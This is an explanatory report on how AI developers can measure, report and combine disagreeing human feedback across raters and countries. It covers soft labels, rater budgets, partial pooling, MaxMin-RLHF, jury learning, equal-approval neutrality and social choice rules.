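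Perspectivists still have to tell a considered minority view from a mistake. For another dataset that Leonardelli and colleagues describe, four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. They then made 7,732 judgments of whether the explanations were valid. A label is probably a mistake if the rater later rejects their own explanation for it, and is harder to dismiss if they still defend it.

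### Soft labels and cross-entropy

The usual way to train on disagreement is to replace the majority label with a soft label. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer x and 40% prefer y. Let q be the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers x, and t the target. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −t ln q − (1 − t) ln(1 − q)

The soft label sets t to 0.6, while the majority label sets it to 1.

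| Model's prediction for x | Loss on the 60–40 target | Loss on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 90% | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 99% | 1.848 | 0.010 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 60%, and it is nearly three times as high at 99%. With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain. In a model with a logistic output, each training step moves the prediction by an amount proportional to t − q. This amount reaches zero at 60% with the soft label but never quite reaches zero with the majority label.

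A model trained on soft labels can predict that four in ten raters will object to an answer, but it needs information about the raters to predict which ones. Even if a reward model accurately predicts a 60–40 split in preferences, reinforcement learning may produce a language model that gives the majority's preferred answer almost every time.

Training on soft labels is closely related to training on every judgment as a separate example. Suppose six of ten people choose one label for an item and four choose the other, and the model gives the first label probability q. Six examples then have a loss of −ln q and four have a loss of −ln(1 − q), and their average is the soft-label loss. The two methods differ only when some items have more raters than others, because separate judgments give more weight to the items with more raters.

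The sample of raters limits how accurate the target can be. If 60% of a population prefers x, the share who prefer x among five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With 20 raters, the standard error falls to 11 points.

### The 2025 shared task

Leonardelli and colleagues organised a competition, or shared task, in which 15 teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets. In one part, teams predicted how raters' judgments of each item would split, and in the other, they predicted each rater's label. The baseline in the table ignores the text and always predicts whatever was most frequent in the training data. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within the same row and the same part of the competition.

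| Dataset | Raters | Division of judgments: best team | Division: baseline | Individual labels: best team | Individual: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no, nine languages | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Same question or not, −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

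The organisers had scored earlier competitions by cross-entropy but dropped it because of its counterintuitive properties. One appears in the loss table above, where a model that predicts a 60–40 split perfectly still has a loss of 0.673. For the two datasets with rating scales, they instead used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. For the other two, they added up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares.

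The irony data most resemble international feedback, and the gains there were modest. The best team's predicted shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, against 26 for the baseline. Some of that error was unavoidable because an item typically had about five raters. If 30% of all possible raters would call a reply ironic, a model that predicted exactly 30% would still miss the share among five raters by 17 points on average. For individual labels, the winner's error rate was 28.9%, against 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team beat the baseline significantly.

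Results were much better on the datasets with only four raters, who had each labelled hundreds of items and explained their labels. The leading teams fed those explanations to their models. A developer predicting reactions to a new answer won't yet have such explanations, so the figures of 0.080 and 0.124 are probably too optimistic for that purpose.

For dataset designers, the most useful finding is that recording which rater gave each label can improve predictions. The three leading teams first predicted each rater's label, then combined these predictions to estimate the share of raters choosing each label. The overall winner made large gains by using examples of a rater's past labels, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller type of model, benefited from nationality and ethnicity data. But every rater in the test data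 had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how well any of these methods would predict new people's judgments.

### American and German feedback on a chatbot

The competition tested classifiers, while Ali and colleagues worked with language models that answer users. They compared five ways to handle disagreement and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote. After excluding about a quarter of their recruits for inattentive or hurried work, they had 563 participants in the United States, 525 in Germany, and seven who gave no country. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender on five scales: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical bias. This produced 27,375 ratings, with about three raters per answer.

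The answers came from a model without safety filters. The researchers sometimes instructed it to respond as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Participants in Germany read machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than distances on the scale. The regression also included country, but the paper's main text reports no result for it. Agreement on toxicity (alpha) was only 0.33 to 0.44 within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity, so members of the same group also disagreed a lot with each other.

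Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's, less than half the 0.084 difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. Models trained on ratings from liberals and White participants scored almost 0.05 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives and Black participants, respectively. GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The lower scores may therefore mean only that GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness more like liberal and White participants do. People from these groups would have to judge the models to settle this.

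Other technical choices had larger effects than the choice of group. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243 and also raised emotional awareness by 0.068. Adding the ratings of emotional awareness raised that gain only to 0.084, an increase that could be due to chance, and shrank the reduction in toxicity to 0.159. With the same combined data, a reinforcement learning method called GRPO reduced toxicity by only 0.020.

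Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, but their results support a narrower claim, because mean ratings worked about as well as keeping every rating, and a mean also hides disagreement. Unlike a majority vote, though, a mean still reflects a strong objection from the minority. If two people rate an answer 2 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority label is 2 and the mean is 3. The safety benefit could come from counting such objections, in which case a developer could get most of it without a soft label.

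### Dividing a budget between items and raters

A developer who can pay for 1,000 judgments could have 1,000 items judged once each or 50 items judged by 20 people each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, looked for the best way to divide such a budget between items and judgments per item. It covered data for comparing two finished models, so the results don't carry over directly to training data.

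The researchers simulated a comparison between two models, A and B. Every item has its own distribution of possible judgments, which they fitted to real datasets, including DICES and D3CODE. The human judgments and model A's outputs both come from this distribution, so A imitates the raters perfectly. Model B's outputs come from a mixture of 70% of that distribution and 30% of a random one. A good test set should show that A is better. For each budget and number of raters, the researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times and calculated how often two equally good models would have produced as large a difference.

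The table gives the smallest budget at which that probability fell to 5% or less. The number in brackets is the number of raters per item that gave the lowest probability.

| Dataset | Scoring by majority label | Scoring by full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3CODE | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
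| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

If the developer scores models by whether they match the majority, it is usually best to use one or two raters per item and spend the money on more items. If the score compares whole distributions of ratings, many raters per item are better. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

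That advice needs some care, because 1,000 judgments at 140 raters per item cover only seven comments. Seven comments may be enough to detect a difference between two simulated models, but they are a poor sample of what people in 21 countries find offensive. When the same study scored full distributions, its confidence intervals for the difference between the models were narrowest with five to seven raters per item for the toxic comments, DICES and D3CODE. The case for more than ten raters therefore depends on using significance tests. Pandita and colleagues also acknowledge that they tried only one kind of error in model B and did not check their results against newly collected data.

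*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports the opposite choice when the goal is to rank systems. Studies with one rating per document produced more stable rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. The findings are compatible because a ranking depends on averages over many documents and does not require estimating how raters disagree on any one of them.

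The simulation in *Forest vs Tree* also treats all judgments as independent, although a strict rater is strict about every item they see. In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) drew repeated samples from real datasets and kept each rater's judgments together. When they measured the average gap between distributions on DICES, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. On the toxic comments it rose from 9 to 20, and the necessary budget doubled to 1,000. Ignoring who made which judgment had made the evidence look stronger than it was. Others can make the same correction only if a dataset shows which judgments came from the same person.

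### What to report

*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), an audit of machine learning papers in social computing, found that only a slim majority of papers with original human labels stated the number of raters in any form. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals, how raters were assigned to items, missing judgments, how common each label is and any patterns in the disagreement.

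Developers who pool feedback from several countries would need to add more. A useful report would contain:

- The individual judgments, each with a code for the rater, the rater's country and the language in which they read the item.
- How the developer recruited the raters, how many came from each country, and how many it removed and why.
- The instructions in every language, including whether raters were to apply a rule or give their own view.
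- Agreement within each country and between each pair of countries, separately for different types of item. Each figure needs an interval that allows for the choice of raters as well as the choice of items.
- The disputed items, including any that the developer dropped before training.
- The pooling rule, meaning how the developer combined judgments, broke ties and weighted countries.

The report should also name the agreement coefficient it uses, because even specialists confuse different coefficients. James describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with unordered categories and no missing data, but in the earlier example of a lenient rater in A and a strict one in B, kappa was 0.12 and alpha was −0.19.

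For the question about the job abroad, such a report would show that eight of ten raters in country A and three of ten in country B preferred x, with 95% intervals of about 49–94% and 11–60%. A reader would see that the countries may well differ but that 20 raters are too few to establish it, neither of which is clear from the pooled figure of 11 out of 20.

Documents from AI developers contain only part of this information. Most InstructGPT comparisons came from one contractor each, HelpSteer3-Preference reports agreement only after filtering, and OpenAI's survey gives no results by country. Meta's Community Alignment dataset is the most complete because it identifies who made each judgment. These are research projects and public datasets, so they don't show what developers do with the private feedback that trains their commercial products.

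### Cost, privacy and the decision that remains

Ten raters per item cost ten times as much as one, so a developer can limit the expense by measuring disagreement on a sample and collecting single judgments for the rest. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 for 5,475 completed evaluations, or $1.10 for each answer that a person rated on all five scales. At that price, having ten raters in each of two countries judge 100 answers would cost $2,200, and the same design with 50 countries would cost $55,000. Platform fees, translation and expert raters would add to these totals. Recording the rater's code and country for judgments the developer is already buying costs very little.

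Privacy is a more serious difficulty. Ali and colleagues recorded age band, gender, country, ethnicity and political position. These categories allow more than 1,000 combinations for 1,095 participants, so many participants probably have a combination that no one else shares. Ratings can also reveal people's beliefs, especially if they rate many answers about religion or abortion. Developers can replace names with random codes, publish broad categories and give only approved researchers access to the full records. They could also publish the country and rater code but withhold other details. Results from the shared task suggest that this would preserve much of the data's value for predicting individual judgments, but nobody could look for divisions by religion or ethnicity within a country. Suppressing figures for very small groups protects their members from identification but hides whether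 the pooled signal serves them badly.

Even a complete report of a disagreement doesn't settle how a model should act. Suppose raters split 60–40. If they disagree about when Malaysia became independent, that is a reason to give both dates and explain them. If they disagree about whether to state a lethal dose of a medicine, a company may reasonably forbid it whatever the majority thinks. If they disagree about using bullet points, either choice is fine. The soft label is the same in all three cases, so a model trained on it learns only how the raters were split.

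A developer who knows that raters in A and B tend to prefer opposite answers to the question about the job abroad could give x everywhere, help each user weigh her own wishes against her parents', or vary the answer by country. From the published figures, people in B could see that always giving x goes against most of their raters, and they could ask the developer to justify that policy.

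## Keeping separate signals and combining them later

A developer has to estimate what people in each country prefer before varying answers by country or deciding openly how much each country counts in a shared model. The developer can use a short calculation to choose between separate estimates, which are noisy, and pooled ones, which are biased.

Suppose groups A and B rate the same answer and their true average ratings differ by d. Each group supplies n ratings, and ratings within a group have variance s². If the developer estimates A's average from A's ratings alone, the expected squared error is

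s² / n

Averaging all 2n ratings halves the random error, but the estimate now aims at the midpoint between the groups, which is d/2 away from A's true average. The expected squared error becomes

s² / 2n + d² / 4

Pooling is more accurate only if d² is below 2s²/n, where d is the gap between the two groups' average ratings, s is the standard deviation within each group, and n is the number of ratings per group. With a standard deviation of 1 point and ten ratings per group, the gap has to be smaller than 0.45 points. With 100 ratings per group, the limit falls to 0.14 points.

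### Partial pooling

The developer can also choose something in between. Let the estimate for A be (1 − b) times A's average plus b times B's average, so b = 0 means separate estimates and b = ½ means full pooling. The expected squared error is

[(1 − b)² + b²] × s²/n + b²d²

and the value of b that minimises it is

b = (s²/n) / (2s²/n + d²)

With no gap, b is ½. As the gap or the number of ratings grows, b approaches zero. At a gap of 0.45 with ten ratings per group, pooling and separation both have an error of 0.10. The best mix gives B's ratings a quarter of the weight and has an error of 0.075.

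In practice nobody knows d, and the observed gap is a poor substitute because random error tends to make it look larger. A developer with many countries can instead estimate how much their true averages vary. This is the variance of the observed country averages minus s²/n, the part that random error would produce. If τ² stands for the result, each country's estimate is w times its own average plus (1 − w) times the overall average, with

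w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

If the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 across countries, w is 0.29 for a country with ten ratings, 0.80 for one with 100 and 0.98 for one with 1,000. A reward model can do much the same by learning one shared reward plus a correction for each country, with a penalty on large corrections.

These weights minimise the average error over all countries, but they can increase the error for an unusual one. Suppose a country with ten ratings has a true average 0.6 points above the rest. Partial pooling keeps 29% of that difference, and the expected squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.10 using the country's own ratings alone. Partial pooling does the most harm to countries with few ratings and distinctive views, and the developer can't identify them without collecting more ratings there.

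### Known groups and inferred groups

The simplest way to keep signals separate is to sort the judgments by country and fit a reward model to each country's judgments. On the question about the job abroad, A's reward model would score x 1.39 higher than y, while B's would score y 0.85 higher than x. This method needs only a country code and enough judgments, but it assumes, as Halpern and colleagues point out, that a group's preferences stay coherent from one context to the next.

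Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer the groups from the judgments instead. Their algorithm needs to know who made each comparison and how many groups to look for. It starts with one reward model per group and then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices.
2. Refit each group's reward model on the judgments of the raters now assigned to it.

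In a test with 60 raters simulated by GPT-4, the algorithm had correctly sorted them all into two groups with different tastes after the fourth round. But GPT-4 was following written descriptions of what to prefer, and the researchers had set the number of groups to two. With real raters, nobody knows the right number, and the algorithm looks for as many groups as the developer requests, even if the raters differ only by chance.

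Sorting people reliably also takes several judgments from each. Suppose one group's reward model gives each of a rater's choices a probability of 0.7 and the other group's gives 0.5. One choice favours the first group by 1.4 to 1, and ten choices favour it by about 29 to 1. Estimating how common each type of rater is can take far fewer judgments per person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under mild conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough, while one is not.

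*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared how well group labels and individual records predict a person's ratings, using a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated social media comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. When a model ignored who was rating, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding labels such as gender, race and political affiliation reduced the error to 0.81, and also learning from each person's other ratings reduced it to 0.61. The labels alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. They did not include country, but country also explained little of the variation in individual ratings in D3CODE and in Meta's survey.

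Country labels still have practical advantages. A developer can ask a new user for their country, but needs several of the user's judgments to place them in an inferred group. Outsiders can check whether a model serves people in country B badly, but they can't tell who belongs to "group 2". Inferred groups may also reflect a preference for long answers rather than a national split that affects only a few questions about family.

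The main danger of country labels is stereotyping. If the model gives y to everyone in B, it ignores the 30% there who prefer x. One remedy is to apply partial pooling to users as well as countries, so that each user's estimate starts at their country's and moves towards their own choices as these accumulate.

### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern and colleagues' set of reward functions doesn't require dividing raters into groups, only knowing the share of raters who preferred each answer. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. On the pooled job-abroad data, functions with a combined weight of 0.55 should score x above y. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the combined weight of the functions that score one answer above the other and the share of raters who preferred that answer.

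The researchers build the set one function at a time:

1. Train a reward model on soft labels.
2. For each pair of answers, calculate how far the set's share still is from the raters' share.
3. Train another reward model to predict these remaining differences, and add it to the set.
4. Recalculate all the weights to minimise the error, and return to step 2 until the error on held-out data stops falling.

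Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed depends on the error the developer will tolerate, not on the number of raters. In experiments on four datasets, sets of two to four functions had lower error on new prompts than the best possible single function. The gains tapered off at around six functions.

That comparison overstates the set's advantage, because the single function always sides with the majority. On a 60–40 split, its squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. An ordinary reward model trained on soft labels can predict 60% and have no error on that pair. The set is more useful in the next stage of training, where a single reward usually produces a language model that gives the majority's answer almost every time. With a set, the developer can train one language model per function, then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random according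 to the weights.

However, the functions need not resemble real people. Suppose half of the raters favour taking the job and prefer secular advice about grief, while the other half favour staying near the parents and prefer religious advice. One function that favours taking the job and religious advice, and another that favours staying and secular advice, would together match both 50–50 splits, though no rater holds either combination of views. Once the rater codes are discarded, no one can detect this error.

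Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove functions that disagree with the population unusually often, with only a limited loss of calibration. This keeps out extreme views that most people would reject, but it could also remove the view of a small country as an outlier.

### Four answers and five rules

If one model has to serve everyone, the developer needs a rule for combining the signals. Suppose the model can answer the question about the job abroad in four ways. Answer x encourages the user to go, and answer y gives most weight to her parents. Answer z makes the case for each side, and answer v only lists questions she could ask herself. The table gives invented approval rates, in percent.

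| Answer | Approval in A | Approval in B | Average if 70% of users live in A | Average with equal weights | Lower approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 90 | 30 | **72** | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| y | 40 | 90 | 55 | **65** | 40 | 50 |
| z | 70 | 55 | 65.5 | 62.5 | **55** | 15 |
| v | 54 | 56 | 54.6 | 55 | 54 | **2** |

Weighting the countries by their number of users selects x, and weighting them equally selects y. Maximising approval in the less satisfied country selects z, as does maximising the product of the two approval rates, which economists call Nash welfare. Minimising the gap between the two rates selects v. No answer is better than another in both countries, so none of these choices is simply a mistake.

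Weighted averages are the easiest to implement, but they require rewards on comparable scales, and the scale of a Bradley-Terry reward depends on how consistently a group chooses. When x leads by 1.39 in A and y leads by 0.85 in B, y has the higher average only if B gets more than 62% of the weight. Giving country B less influence may be reasonable if its lead is smaller because opinion there is more divided, but not if its raters were just less careful.

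### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues argue for raising the reward of the worst-off group, starting from what they call an impossibility result. They compare how well a group does under a model trained on the pooled reward with how well it would do under a model trained for that group alone. Under their assumptions, the loss is at least proportional to

ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of other groups. If the share falls from a half to a tenth and nothing else changes, this minimum loss rises by 80%. The theorem rules out a pooled model that is ideal for a distinctive group. It doesn't rule out an acceptable compromise, and MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single model, so when groups want opposite things it can only change who bears the loss.

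The researchers also trained ordinary reward models on judgments from two simulated groups, in different proportions.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage had already occurred at a ratio of two to one, where the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance.

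MaxMin-RLHF starts with a separate reward model for each known or inferred group. At each training step, it calculates every group's average reward under the current language model, then updates the model towards the preferences of the group with the lowest average. The usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model still applies.

In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. With a larger model and three pairs of groups, answers from MaxMin-RLHF beat answers from the original model 54% to 60% of the time for every group. Ordinary RLHF on a ten-to-one mix won only 45% or 46% of the time for the minority groups. GPT-4 judged the answers on only 50 test prompts, so any single difference could be due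 to chance, but all three pairs showed the same pattern.

The film reviews were an easy case because a review can be both short and positive, whereas a single answer can't advise the user both to take the job and to stay.

Deciding which group is worst off is a deeper problem. Adding 5 to all of A's rewards changes no predicted choice, yet it could make B the group with the lowest reward. Developers therefore need a common reference point, such as each group's gain over the original model, and comparisons alone don't supply one. The rule also ignores group size, so if the sorting algorithm puts a few careless raters in their own group, their choices could steer the whole model.

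### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues let the developer choose whose judgments count, and in what proportion, by specifying the makeup of a simulated jury, such as six men and six women. Their system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new item, using the item's text, the rater's groups and the rater's other judgments. It draws many juries that fit the developer's description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median of these averages.

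For the job abroad, a jury with six members from each country would cast 6.6 of its 12 votes for x on average. A jury with four members from A and eight from B would cast 5.6, and x would lose. Averaging a jury's ratings therefore weights each group by its number of seats. Anyone can see these weights and change them without collecting new data. Developers can also vary the jury by subject, for example by giving women more seats when a comment is about women.

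Gordon and colleagues asked content moderators to design juries for an online community. In the juries they analysed, from 16 moderators, non-White jurors had 2.9 times the share they had in the dataset. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that a jury's composition affects its decisions, but there is no independent standard for judging whether the changed decisions were better.

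Predicting individuals' judgments also reduced differences in accuracy between groups. The model that didn't distinguish between raters was off by 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.87 for White raters, while the jury model was off by 0.65 and 0.60. But the jury model makes predictions for people with few ratings by borrowing from similar people, and Gordon and colleagues warn that it can borrow too much. A juror from B could then be assigned an opinion learned mainly from A. Taking the median protects against errors about a few jurors, but not against an error that affects most of them. The researchers' interface rejects groups with too few raters to fill the juries, which prevents the worst cases but leaves those groups unrepresented.

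### Maximum equal approval

Weighting groups and protecting the worst-off are both ways to choose among the available answers. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) asks what kind of answer opposing sides could accept. He argues that on a controversial topic, a model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side. He calls this maximum equal approval.

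*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure. It keeps only answers on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. It then chooses the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval rates. If answers can vary continuously, and some favour each side, this answer also maximises the lower approval rate. With a few fixed answers, the two rules can differ. In the table of four answers, the smallest-gap rule selects v, although z would raise approval in A by 16 points and lower it in B by only one. A developer could maximise the lower approval rate instead, which made little difference in the paper's data.

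In one study, 7,434 people in the United States stated their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control and rated AI answers to questions taken from Reddit. Approval scores run from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

| Answer from GPT-5.4 | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
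| Gives each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |

People who disagreed about policy often approved of the same answer. On average, each side's approval was only about 0.06 lower for a balanced answer than for one that took its side. The balanced answer was also the best of the eight tested, by the equal-approval rule, on 60% of the issues. This suggests that developers with conflicting signals can achieve more by writing a better answer than by finding the best rule for choosing between x and y.

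Some hard cases don't show up in the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying there weren't two sides to consider. Participants were also judging answers to other people's questions. A user deciding on her own job offer may want advice more than a fair summary of two positions.

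Equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one, which Stray and colleagues see as a protection for minorities. They acknowledge the criticism that treating unequal sides equally can preserve an imbalance of power, but reply that people often disagree about which side has more power.

Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. The researchers suggest a clustering method that, with k sides, guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With five sides, the threshold is 20%, so a small country could go unrepresented. People may also approve of answers that are false. Stray and colleagues expect people to mark down misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they tested policy questions and leave this for future work.

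### The choice of rule as a social choice

The table of four answers illustrates a general problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count selects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, selects A. Ranked pairs starts from the head-to-head results. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the results form a cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, and selects B.

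Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who combine conflicting feedback are making a collective decision, even if they don't think of it that way, and should use social choice theory, which studies such decisions. Developers who leave the matter to the training loss are still choosing a rule, because training on pooled comparisons leads to a voting rule called the Borda count. Any rule they choose will have drawbacks. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it always follows one particular person.

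The theory offers a way to check how a rule can fail. For example, adding near-duplicate options can change the winner. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly between them, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices. The Borda count is also vulnerable to duplicates. This matters for language models because they produce many answers that differ only in wording. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a correction that gives answers less weight in training if many similar ones are present, though developers must first define "similar".

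Another weakness is strategic feedback. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the first rater reports 0, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 that rater wants, while the median stays at 6. A rule that favours the worst-off group can also be manipulated. In the table of four answers, it selects z, but if raters in B pretended that only 35% of them approved of z and v, it would select y, which 90% of B like.

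The argument's weak point is that it treats raters as voters. Companies usually recruit and pay raters, and most users never know that the raters took part. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters the way organisers choose members of citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives. They leave open whether every rater should count equally, since a developer might reasonably give experienced raters more weight. Developers can use social choice theory to work out the consequences of such decisions, but they still have to defend them.

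### Separate models and common limits

A developer can avoid recombining the signals by giving each population its own model. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a dinner party that splits up instead of dragging a minority to a restaurant it dislikes. The developer can split the population by country from the start, or collect feedback first and split based on it. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that splitting can divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals may conflict when they interact.

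People more often worry that each model will tell its users what they want to hear. Stray and colleagues would rather have one source that opposing groups trust than several conflicting ones, and Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward functions small partly to avoid echo chambers. Stray and colleagues' figures suggest that the incentive to please users in this way is modest on most issues, because balanced answers lose little approval, but strong on a few like abortion. Developers can limit the harm by letting separate signals affect advice and style but not facts.

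A reward model for B alone would also favour the jokes about B's religious minority. With 70% of raters there accepting them, the jokes' reward is higher by 0.85. MaxMin-RLHF would protect the minority only if the developer or the sorting algorithm had identified it as a group. Subtracting a fixed penalty of 1 from the reward for such jokes would reverse that lead, but at 80% acceptance the lead before the penalty is 1.39, so the jokes would still score higher.

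A firmer safeguard is to remove prohibited answers first and apply the separate signals only to the rest, so that no majority can override a prohibition. Stray and colleagues accept such a limit when they say that incitement to imminent violence should get no representation, however many people support it. The developer must still decide who writes the prohibitions. If the developer consults only B's majority, the prohibitions may not cover the jokes.
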